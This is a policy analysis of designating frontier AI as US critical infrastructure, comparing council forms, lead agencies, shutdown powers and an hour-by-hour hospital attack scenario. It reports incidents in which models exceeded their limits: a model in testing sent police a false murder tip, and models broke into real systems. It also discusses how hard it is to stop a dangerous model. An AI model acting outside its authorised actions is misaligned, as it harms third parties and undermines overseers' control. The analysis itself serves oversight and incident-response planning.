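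AI companies, which have an obvious interest in shaping their own rules, have made requests that designation would at most partly meet. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommended treating advanced AI as "something akin to" critical infrastructure, meaning that government and developers should work together to protect models from theft and misuse. A sector could plausibly help with that. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) went further and proposed that developers be required to test for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators, disclose incidents and be accountable to the government. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that can evaluate frontier AI, and argues that no single company should decide the pace of innovation. Designation would not create the obligations that Anthropic describes or the evaluators that OpenAI wants.

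In May, a group of trade associations, including the Business Software Alliance and the Independent Community Bankers of America, made the more modest request that the government update existing coordination channels and work with developers on voluntary practices, according to *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination* (Salivio, 2026).

### The four tests, applied twice

CISA's four tests for a new sector give different answers for ARI's whole supply chain and for frontier developers alone.

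| Test | Whole supply chain | Frontier developers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a coherent group? | Doubtful, because chip factories, data centres and developers do very different work | Yes, because a few companies provide much the same service |
| Would disruption be debilitating? | Probably | Unclear if one developer fails; plausible if several share a fault |
| Do existing arrangements leave a gap? | Partly, since existing sectors already include much of it | Yes, because most federal arrangements are voluntary |
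| Do members need to work together more? | Some do, often with companies in other sectors | Yes, because one trick may work on several rivals' models |

**Coherence.** ARI's "primary purpose" rule is hard to apply to a data centre that trains a model one month and hosts ordinary websites the next. The AI supply chain is also already part of many other sectors, and the same kind of overlap counted against making space a sector. ARI replies that AI, unlike space, has no regulators with comparable authority over its risks. This is a good argument that there is a gap in governance, but it does not make chip factories and chatbots one industry. Developers are a more natural group, although its membership would change as companies fell behind or new ones caught up.

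**Governance.** CISA already leads the two sectors that cover data centres, so American Security Project overstates the gap when it claims that no federal agency is responsible for coordinating with them or leading the response to an attack on them. The gap is clearer for developers. RAND observes that some have made voluntary security commitments but face competitive pressures. A developer that spends an extra month securing its model may lose customers to one that does not. However, this gap is largely a lack of binding rules, which designation would not supply.

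*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how to coordinate a response if prevention fails. Companies bear the cost of preparing while the benefits spread to everyone, so they invest too little. Mengesha suggests commitments made in advance, shared protocols and standing venues for coordination. A sector council could provide such a venue, but so could other bodies. The Frontier Model Forum already lets its members warn one another, and even without AI being designated a sector, officials have urged utilities and AI developers to talk. The developers still have no standing plan with the government for responding to a dangerous model.

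ARI's case is weaker than it first appears because most of its evidence of physical disruption concerns data centres and the power and communications they need, while its evidence of new kinds of risk mainly concerns models. It would therefore be hard to show that a sector for data centres had new risks, or that an outage in a sector for developers would be debilitating.

### How much would an outage hurt?

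Many of the figures measure how much people use AI, not how much they depend on it. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications several times a week or daily. Many of them could probably manage without it for a day. American Security Project gives a better figure of more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the public sector. In these uses, the system's output is the main basis for a significant decision. Even in these cases, an agency may be able to postpone the decision or give it back to its staff.

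Cloud outages have done more visible damage. In October 2025 a fault in one Amazon Web Services region disrupted payment apps, banks, telephone companies and Delta Air Lines. It lasted less than a day and may have cost billions of dollars, according to Montgomery's testimony, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi lost access to transport, food delivery and financial services. But both disruptions would have been about as bad if none of Amazon's customers had used AI, so they are better evidence for protecting cloud computing than for making AI a sector.

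Outages of AI services have been milder. On 4 June 2024 ChatGPT failed for several hours, and Anthropic's Claude and the search service Perplexity had trouble the same morning. ChatGPT's users may have moved to them and overloaded them. If so, the other services struggled because many users switched at once, even though any one user could switch easily. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, so moving from one to the other did not help.

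Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 lasted longer but was also a weak test, because Fable 5 had been available for only days and few customers could have built anything essential on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for two years would be more serious.

How hard it is to switch AI systems depends on the user. Someone who wants help with a letter can open another chatbot within minutes. A hospital that uses an AI agent to process prescriptions has to connect the replacement to its records, test it and teach staff to recognise its mistakes. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer people able to take over the work. Losing a single developer could therefore become debilitating gradually, with no obvious turning point.

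### Overlap with information technology

AI developers fit easily in the information technology (IT) sector, so a new sector could duplicate it. ARI answers that attacks on models differ from attacks on ordinary software and need specialised attention. That is true, but the IT sector already includes very different businesses. Hayden points out that CISA's director can now add individual companies to existing sectors under ANCHOR-CI. CISA could therefore bring in the developers missing from the IT council without creating a new sector.

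The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, objects more broadly, calling current infrastructure policy a "rickety construction" with unclear boundaries and "simply unfit" for regulating AI. This criticism applies less to a sector that only coordinates companies. But ARI also wants CISA to work with companies on enforceable security standards, which would need a much clearer boundary than "primary purpose" provides.

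### Which agency should lead?

In its report, ARI calls for an "AI-specific" lead agency but doesn't name one. Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA made the most sense because of its legal mission, its experience with eight other sectors and its work on cyber problems that cross industries. Hayden predicted a bureaucratic turf war, since the Commerce Department and the Treasury have had more prominent roles in AI policy under Trump.

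None of the three agencies clearly combines the expertise, industry trust and resources that CISA thinks a lead agency needs. The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, tests models and knows more than CISA about how they behave. But Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, which may make developers more guarded, and it has less experience with hospitals and water companies. The Treasury runs Gold Eagle, but most of its relationships are with banks. CISA has the widest contacts among infrastructure operators but is short of staff.

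The best choice of lead agency depends on what the sector includes. CISA would suit a sector of data centres and chip makers, where intrusion and sabotage are the main worries. Commerce would probably suit a sector of frontier developers better, because the lead agency would need to understand why a model was behaving dangerously. The two agencies could also lead the sector jointly, as the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Transportation do for transport. That might end the rivalry, but they would have to agree beforehand which one calls the developers in an emergency.

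Andersen's view that relationships should come first makes sense during an incident, when a company will call the officials it already knows. It works less well as a permanent arrangement, because the designated agency has the legal duties to assess risks and support the response. Without such an agency, Congress would not know whom to hold responsible.

### A weakened CISA and uneven sectors

The American Security Project wants Congress to increase CISA's funding and staff when the government creates the new sector. A president can designate a sector alone, but the money has to come from Congress, and the president's latest budget proposed further cuts. Creating an AI sector without new money might take analysts away from water or health care, which have fewer resources of their own than AI developers do.

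Kolasky raised a related worry, that officials might just "layer on another sector" and tell it to work like the other 16, which perform very unevenly. Supporters can reply that frontier AI has only a few leading companies, so a council could bring all of them together quickly. That would help them share warnings, but a council would not supply the substitutes or the regulators that seem to have helped other sectors more.

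### Industry capture and help for incumbents

A council of AI developers could shape the rules that its members have to follow, possibly in closed meetings. But excluding the companies would be unwise, because they know the most about their own systems. The electricity industry has a partial solution. Its standards body, NERC, drafts reliability standards with the industry's help, but a federal commission must approve them before they become binding. A similar arrangement for AI would need a regulator with the power to reject weak drafts, which Congress would have to grant.

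Designation could also favour the largest companies. ARI wants the lead agency to coordinate financing and Defense Production Act powers, and to help speed up construction, for example through faster permits. This help could be very valuable, since American Security Project reports that about 60% of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, with power in short supply. A developer that got electricity a year before a smaller rival would have a large advantage unrelated to safety.

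Officials could avoid much of this problem by keeping commercial help out of the designation. They could give threat warnings to every developer that met a published technical threshold, including companies that release open-weight models, and handle permits separately. They should also make clear that being essential does not entitle a company to a rescue. If a developer went bankrupt, the government would aim to keep hospitals working, and another supplier might do that just as well.

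### When the service is the danger

The most fundamental objection is that the sector system exists to keep services running and protect them from attackers, but in an AI emergency the service itself may be the danger. If criminals are using a model to break into hospitals, the model may be working perfectly, and the right response may be to shut it down, which is the kind of outage sector plans normally try to prevent.

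One of ARI's own examples raises this problem. ARI warns that a compromised model could appear to work normally while malicious code spread through the software it helped write. The service would look excellent by the usual measures of reliability, but the developer would need to stop at least its coding functions to limit the damage.

Some resilience measures would make a model harder to stop. The American Security Project recommends keeping copies of important systems in different data centres, sometimes hundreds of miles apart. That protects a service against a storm or a bomb, but it could also keep a dangerous model running after an operator disconnects one site, unless engineers have built a way to stop every copy. Reliable service also encourages customers to get rid of their alternatives, so a shutdown does more harm the longer the service has been reliable.

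*The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) proposes a national AI compact built around "capability, control, and continuity". Control and continuity are usually compatible, since a developer that understands its model can generally keep it both safe and available. They can conflict when officials suspect that a widely used model is dangerous but cannot yet prove it.

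Supporters of a sector can point out that infrastructure companies sometimes stop a service to protect the public. Californian utilities turn off power lines in dry, windy weather to avoid starting wildfires, and in October 2019 Pacific Gas and Electric cut off hundreds of thousands of customers. Colonial shut its pipeline when staff could not tell how far an attack had spread. Being in a critical sector did not prevent either decision. But Pacific Gas and Electric had gone into bankruptcy in January 2019, facing enormous claims over earlier fires, so it had a strong financial reason to be cautious. A developer whose model helps criminals attack a hospital might bear much less of the cost, and it would lose revenue by stopping the service.

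#### Nuclear power and chemicals

Nuclear power is protected as critical infrastructure and is also dangerous in itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and can order them to close. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down after discovering an error in a computer program engineers had used to check whether pipes would survive an earthquake. The reactors' owners did not have to negotiate a joint shutdown, because each could follow the commission's order. A similar situation in AI would be finding the same flaw in several companies' models.

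The commission got its power from the licensing system 19 years before the government began organising infrastructure by sector. Nuclear power therefore shows that a country can protect an industry and still have the power to stop it, but that power did not come from sector status.

Chemicals are a closer precedent because the Department of Homeland Security was both the sector's lead agency and a regulator. Its chemical security programme began in 2007 and covered plants whose materials terrorists might steal or release. Under a 2014 law, the secretary could order a plant to safely reduce or cease operations if a security violation or possible terrorist attack posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The department lost this power when Congress let the programme expire in July 2023, although chemicals remained a sector.

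| | Nuclear reactor | Chemical plant | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order it to stop? | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Homeland Security could under its security programme until July 2023; some other regulators have emergency powers | No federal agency has a general power; Commerce can restrict foreign users |
| What can customers use instead? | Other power stations, since grid operators keep reserves | Stocks or other producers, for many chemicals | Another model, if it does not have the same flaw |
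| Does stopping it remove the danger? | Mostly, if the fuel stays cool | Mostly, if the plant also secures its stored chemicals | Only if no copies or agents are running elsewhere |

Shutting down can fail to prevent harm even in these older industries. The reactors operating at Fukushima in March 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel melted after the tsunami cut off the power for cooling. With AI, if somebody has stolen a model's weights, switching off the developer's servers will cut off legitimate customers but won't stop the thief from running a copy elsewhere.

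Officials would also find it harder to decide when to stop a model than when to stop a reactor. A reactor's licence includes operating limits that define when staff must shut it down. Nobody has agreed on equivalent limits for frontier models. The same ability can also be both useful and dangerous, so restricting a model to verified users may sometimes be better than shutting it down completely.

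Aviation may be a better comparison in this respect, because many aircraft carry the same software. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) groups aviation, civilian nuclear power and frontier AI together as "security-critical", and proposes a legal system for handling AI incidents after a model is released. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes involving the same flight control software, and most passengers could travel on other aircraft. But the agency was one of the last major regulators to act, which shows that officials with the legal power to stop a product may not use it promptly.

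Better reporting would help officials act sooner, but CIRCIA, the federal cyber reporting law, would probably miss many of the frontier AI incidents that matter. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted in June that the government had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

Each of these industries relied on a separate law for the power to order a shutdown, though none is evidence that protection and shutdown are incompatible. For AI, Congress would need to decide which agency could order a shutdown, what evidence it would need and how a developer could challenge the order. Without such a law, making AI a sector would give officials more reasons to keep a model running without giving them any new way to stop it.

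A sector could still make a shutdown less harmful if its plans protected the services that use AI instead of the models. For example, a hospital might plan for pharmacists to check prescriptions by hand for three days, practise doing so and keep enough trained staff. Officials could then suspend a faulty model with less risk to patients. The same preparations would help in an ordinary outage, so they would be worth making even if nobody ordered a model to stop.

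## What form could an AI council take, and what could it do in an emergency?

The quickest way to create an AI council is probably under ANCHOR-CI, because CISA's director can approve one without waiting for the president. In an emergency, the council could connect hospitals, developers and officials within hours and help them plan a response, but it could not order a developer to withdraw a model. It also could not help until somebody noticed the problem. In 2026, Anthropic took more than ten weeks to notice that one of its models had sent a false murder tip to the police.

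### Four possible forms

The times in this table are rough estimates, based where possible on how long similar steps have taken.

| Form | Legal step | Time to set up | Members | Lead agency | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sector | The president designates it, normally after a recommendation from the homeland security secretary | One to three years | Companies across the new sector, with CISA's approval | CISA, Commerce or both | High, because the lead agency's duties are in statute |
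| Subsector of information technology | The president designates it; it is unclear whether the secretary could do so alone | About a year | Mainly developers, with CISA's approval | CISA | Fairly high, though "subsector" has no agreed definition |
| Cross-sector or industry council under ANCHOR-CI | CISA's director approves it | One to six months | Whomever CISA approves, which could include hospitals and utilities | CISA | Low, because ANCHOR-CI ends in mid-2028 unless the secretary renews it |
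| AI-ISAC alone | None, if companies found it themselves | Six months to a year | Companies that pay and accept its rules | None | Depends on members' fees and interest |

Election infrastructure, which had a government council within a year of its designation, is the best guide to the first two forms. A full AI sector would probably take longer because several agencies might want to lead it. They could argue about this in the Federal Senior Leadership Council, which helps CISA's director review the list of sectors, according to its charter (CISA, 2024). Biden decided against creating a space systems sector more than two years after CISA suggested one. An AI subsector within information technology would avoid most of this dispute because the Department of Homeland Security already leads that sector.

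ANCHOR-CI offers a choice between two kinds of council. An industry council would consist mainly of developers, who might discuss their models' weaknesses more freely without customers present. A cross-sector council could also include the hospitals and power companies that an attack would hit. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion article by a former CISA employee, calls cross-sector councils the most important of the new types and lists AI threats as a possible subject for one. The writer is very enthusiastic about ANCHOR-CI, but the reasoning applies well to AI. A flaw at one cloud provider can harm hospitals, pipelines and banks at once, and so could misuse of one model.

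The cross-sector council looks better for emergencies. Its main weakness is that a secretary could end it at any time, as Noem did with CIPAC. CISA would also have to finish ANCHOR-CI's bylaws first, or the council would begin without settled procedures. Companies also have limited time for meetings, and Kelly Rae Murray, writing in HSToday, expects many will struggle to decide which of the new councils to join. Developers might therefore send junior staff if officials invited them to several.

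An AI-ISAC would need nobody's permission. It could have analysts on duty day and night, which a council normally lacks. But an ISAC alone gives officials and chief executives no place to make joint plans, so it would work best alongside a council. The existing IT-ISAC could serve as the AI-ISAC at first.

### A standards body instead?

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a regulatory alternative on 14 July 2026. His Frontier AI Standards Body would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Submitting them would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

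Hassabis wanted the body to begin work within months, ideally "before year-end" (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Among his competitors, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the idea "excellent" (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful" (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. The administration considered a similar plan (Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026) and circulated a draft executive order, which then stalled (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

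Companies may like the plan partly because they would pay for their own regulator. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They suggest using only money from outside the industry to write the safety standards, and having developers pay for shared testing tools. They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. Nguyen used to be the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, which adds some weight to that warning.

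Unlike a council, the standards body could eventually keep an untested model off the American market. That would probably require an act of Congress. FINRA's authority over brokers comes from federal law, and an executive order could not easily give the standards body similar authority over AI developers.

The body would be less useful once a model was on sale. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks, but slowing work on the next model does not stop misuse of the current one. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that developers disagree about how much power an evaluator should have. OpenAI's proposal would not let the evaluator block a release, whereas Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one. Only the power to reverse a release would help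 if criminals were already using the model. The body's testers could still help a council, because they would already know the model and have tools to examine it.

### Why each developer prepares too little

Whatever form a council takes, its members have to prepare for emergencies that may never happen. Mengesha describes a mismatch in which a developer pays for preparations that mostly benefit other people.

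Suppose a developer could spend $10 million a year to keep a team on standby to handle misuse of its models, and the team would prevent $100 million of damage a year. If the developer would have borne only $5 million of that damage, hiring the team would lose it $5 million a year, although society would gain $90 million. A competitor without such a team could spend the money on a better product.

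Mengesha gives several other reasons. Vague plans let managers decide later and help a company negotiate with regulators, while a published trigger commits it in advance. The trigger is also hard to set correctly. If it is too sensitive, people start to ignore the false alarms, and if it is not sensitive enough, harm grows unnoticed. Finally, developers are unsure what level of risk calls for action and whether their rivals would act too. Cooperation collapsed under similar uncertainty in experiments where players had to contribute money jointly to avoid a climate disaster but did not know how much was enough.

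The argument is convincing about the direction of the problem but does not include an estimate of its size. A developer whose model helped shut down hospitals might face lawsuits and new regulation and lose customers, so its share of the damage could be much larger than in the example. Developers' safety policies also already contain triggers. But Mengesha observes that these mostly concern what one company will do about its own model, and other companies and hospitals cannot plan around decisions they don't know about.

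Mengesha looks to older fields for remedies:

- **Commitments made in advance.** Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, so officials do not have to decide in the middle of a crisis whether to tell anyone.
- **Shared protocols.** The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, which lets people in different countries understand at once how serious an event is.
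- **Standing venues.** The model here is the American system of lead agencies and sector councils.

To combine these, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a set of emergency scenarios written by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what staff or money they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and might discover, for example, that a hospital chain expects a developer to answer calls at night, when the developer has nobody on duty.

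A company with good plans could get access to public computing resources or government contracts. It might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised. These incentives would need a government programme and probably new law. A basic version without them needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises, so a council could start one soon after its first meeting.

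Mengesha admits that companies might file impressive plans that they cannot or will not carry out. Exercises should expose some of these. Sharing plans among competitors could also create an antitrust problem, which the paper does not discuss. A developer can tell officials privately when it would suspend a model, but if competitors read one another's suspension plans and adjust their own to match, a plaintiff could cite this as evidence of an agreement. The council should therefore keep each developer's suspension plans from its competitors until it has a lawful procedure for joint action.

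### A hospital emergency, hour by hour

Suppose attackers use ordinary paid accounts on a popular AI model to write software that locks hospital computers. Three hospital chains have lost their patient records and are sending ambulances elsewhere. The timeline starts when an analyst at one of them finds files showing which model the attackers used. Suppose also that a cross-sector AI council already exists and has practised for a similar attack.

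| Time | Who must know | Who decides | What the council can arrange | What needs legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | Hospital managers, the developer's duty staff, the health ISAC, CISA, the health department and the FBI | Hospitals, on what to disconnect; the developer, on which accounts to block | Direct contact between the hospital and the developer | Compelling the developer to hand over account records |
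| Six hours | Other developers, companies that resell the model, and hospitals nationwide | Each developer, for its own model | Tests of whether the same method works on other models; one technical alert for hospitals | Protection from lawsuits for rivals that exchange details of the attack |
| One day | Chief executives, senior officials and the public | The developer, on suspending the model or some of its functions | A list of users who should keep access; a common public message | A suspension that several developers agree on, or one that the government orders |
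| One week | Software makers, state regulators and Congress | The developer, on restoring the model; hospitals, on reconnecting their systems | Shared tests for a safe return to service; a date for the review | Forcing a developer to keep the model off, or hospitals to install patches |

**Within the first hour**, the developer can block the accounts under its terms of service, and it should not wait for a meeting to do so. Federal law generally lets service providers volunteer customer records to officials when somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. Otherwise, investigators usually need a subpoena, court order or warrant. The council's main contribution at this stage is a phone number that is staffed around the clock, because an analyst at a hospital probably has no contact at the developer and the ordinary customer support line would be too slow.

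Blocking the accounts may not stop the attack, because criminals can open new ones with stolen identities or switch to another company's model.

A council is probably most useful about six hours into the emergency. The developer can show its competitors how the attackers got around its safeguards, so that each can check whether the same method works on its own model. Federal testers who examined the model before its release may be able to help. The health department and the ISAC can send hospitals the technical traces of the attack. Developers have reason to help even though they compete, since any of their models could be exploited next.

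ANCHOR-CI meetings are closed, but AFCEA reports that CISA must post an agenda for each one. Officials should be careful not to name the model or the method in the agenda, because that would reveal to the attackers what investigators had learned.

**After one day**, the attackers may have moved to a second developer's model, and both companies have to consider suspending some functions. Turning off the ability to write code might stop most of the misuse, but hospital technicians may be using it to repair their systems, so at this point the developers would need a list of priority users.

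Each developer can suspend its own model. To agree on a suspension, the two developers need a section 708 agreement negotiated before the emergency, or they risk an antitrust lawsuit. The government could use export controls to cut off foreign nationals, as it did with Anthropic in June, but it has no general power to order the models shut down. An Australian minister might be able to order the developers to act if the attack also hit hospitals there.

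California's 24-hour deadline for reporting an imminent risk to life may also apply if the attack meets the state's definition of a critical safety incident.

A week into the emergency, paying customers will be pressing the developer to restore the model fully. A council could agree in advance on tests that a repaired model should pass, and government testers could run them, but the developer would still decide whether to restore it. Gold Eagle may have helped software makers repair the flaws that the attackers used, but many hospitals will not have installed the patches. The Change Healthcare attack showed that recovery can take much longer than a week, so members should expect to keep working together.

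### If anyone can download the model

The plan changes a great deal if the attackers are running an open-weight model on their own computers. No council member can recall the model, not even its developer. The developer has no accounts to block in the first hour and may know less about the attack than the hospital does. Khan notes that developers cannot observe incidents once a model's weights are public, so requiring them to report incidents would miss those involving open models.

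Within six hours, the council's members could have their own copies of the model. They could study which flaws it finds and what its attack software looks like without asking the developer for access. Cloud companies could look for customers using rented machines in the attack. Investigators would normally need a warrant to seize those machines, and help from another government if the machines were abroad.

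After a day, the council would have no suspension to negotiate. It could ask the websites that distribute the model to stop offering it, which would make the model harder for new attackers to find but would not affect existing copies. By the end of the week, most of the useful work would be done by hospital staff repairing flaws and isolating old equipment. This work is also worth doing when the model is closed, but in that case the developer can give the hospitals more time.

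A council should therefore include companies that release open-weight models, the platforms that distribute them and the cloud companies that run them, as well as the largest closed developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed its framework for reviewing frontier models.

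### The false tip in Philadelphia

The timetable above starts when somebody realises that a model is involved. A much less serious case in 2026 shows how long that can take. Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one of these pages, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a false tip about a sighting of someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions had ruled out actions such as creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

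| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report | 83 |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of discovery, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the date when Anthropic told the police. Police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not noticed the tip either, because their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

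A council could not have shortened the first 72 days of the delay, because nobody knew there was anything to report, but it might have shortened the next nine. Anthropic was investigating several cases at the time, and it judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that they had "minimal real-world impact". The company would presumably have called sooner if lives had been at risk. But it could not judge how serious the tip was before finding it, so low severity does not excuse the first 72 days.

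A hospital would notice a problem much sooner than the police did, because its computers would stop working, but it might not know for weeks that an AI model was involved. The developer has the records that could reveal this, but it has to search them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how difficult that can be. The company first searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It missed a fourth, from January, until it found more records in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

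These records came from tests, and searching customers' conversations raises harder privacy questions. Still, both cases suggest that a council's members should promise to look for misuse regularly, as well as report what they happen to find. METR's part in the second case, though accidental, also supports letting outsiders check.

### What a workable agreement should contain

Companies will be cautious about signing anything. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises them to consider voluntary commitments carefully and check that they match their legal duties and what they tell Congress and regulators. A short agreement that members can keep is therefore more realistic than an ambitious one. It should contain at least five things.

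1. **Named contacts.** Each member gives the council a duty officer and a deputy whom others can reach at any hour. The agencies also name one official whom developers should call first, since CISA, the health department, the Treasury and the White House task force could all claim that role. Somebody tests the numbers every month.

2. **Authority to act.** Each developer's duty officer can block accounts and switch off a dangerous function for a limited time, such as 24 hours, without waiting for the chief executive. The agreement says who can extend this. Any plan for several developers to suspend service together goes into a separate section 708 agreement.

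3. **Severity levels.** Members agree on a simple scale with a deadline for each level, as in the table below. If they are unsure, they use the higher level and lower it later.

4. **Rules for shared information.** The agreement says who may see a report, what the recipient may do with it and when the sender must remove patients' and customers' names. Members share technical details of an attack but not prices, customers or plans for new products. They mark sensitive reports for legal protection before an emergency makes them forget.

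5. **Review afterwards.** Within 30 days, the members write down when each of them learned of the problem, whom they told and what they did. Somebody who took no part in the response checks the account against the records. The council publishes a version without the details that would help an attacker, and uses the full one to plan its next exercise.

| Level | What has happened | Deadline for telling those affected |
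|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model has acted outside its instructions but done little or no harm, as in Philadelphia | Three days after discovery |
| 2 | A model has broken into a system, or is helping somebody else to do so | Six hours after discovery |
| 3 | Lives are at risk, or an essential service has stopped | One hour after discovery |
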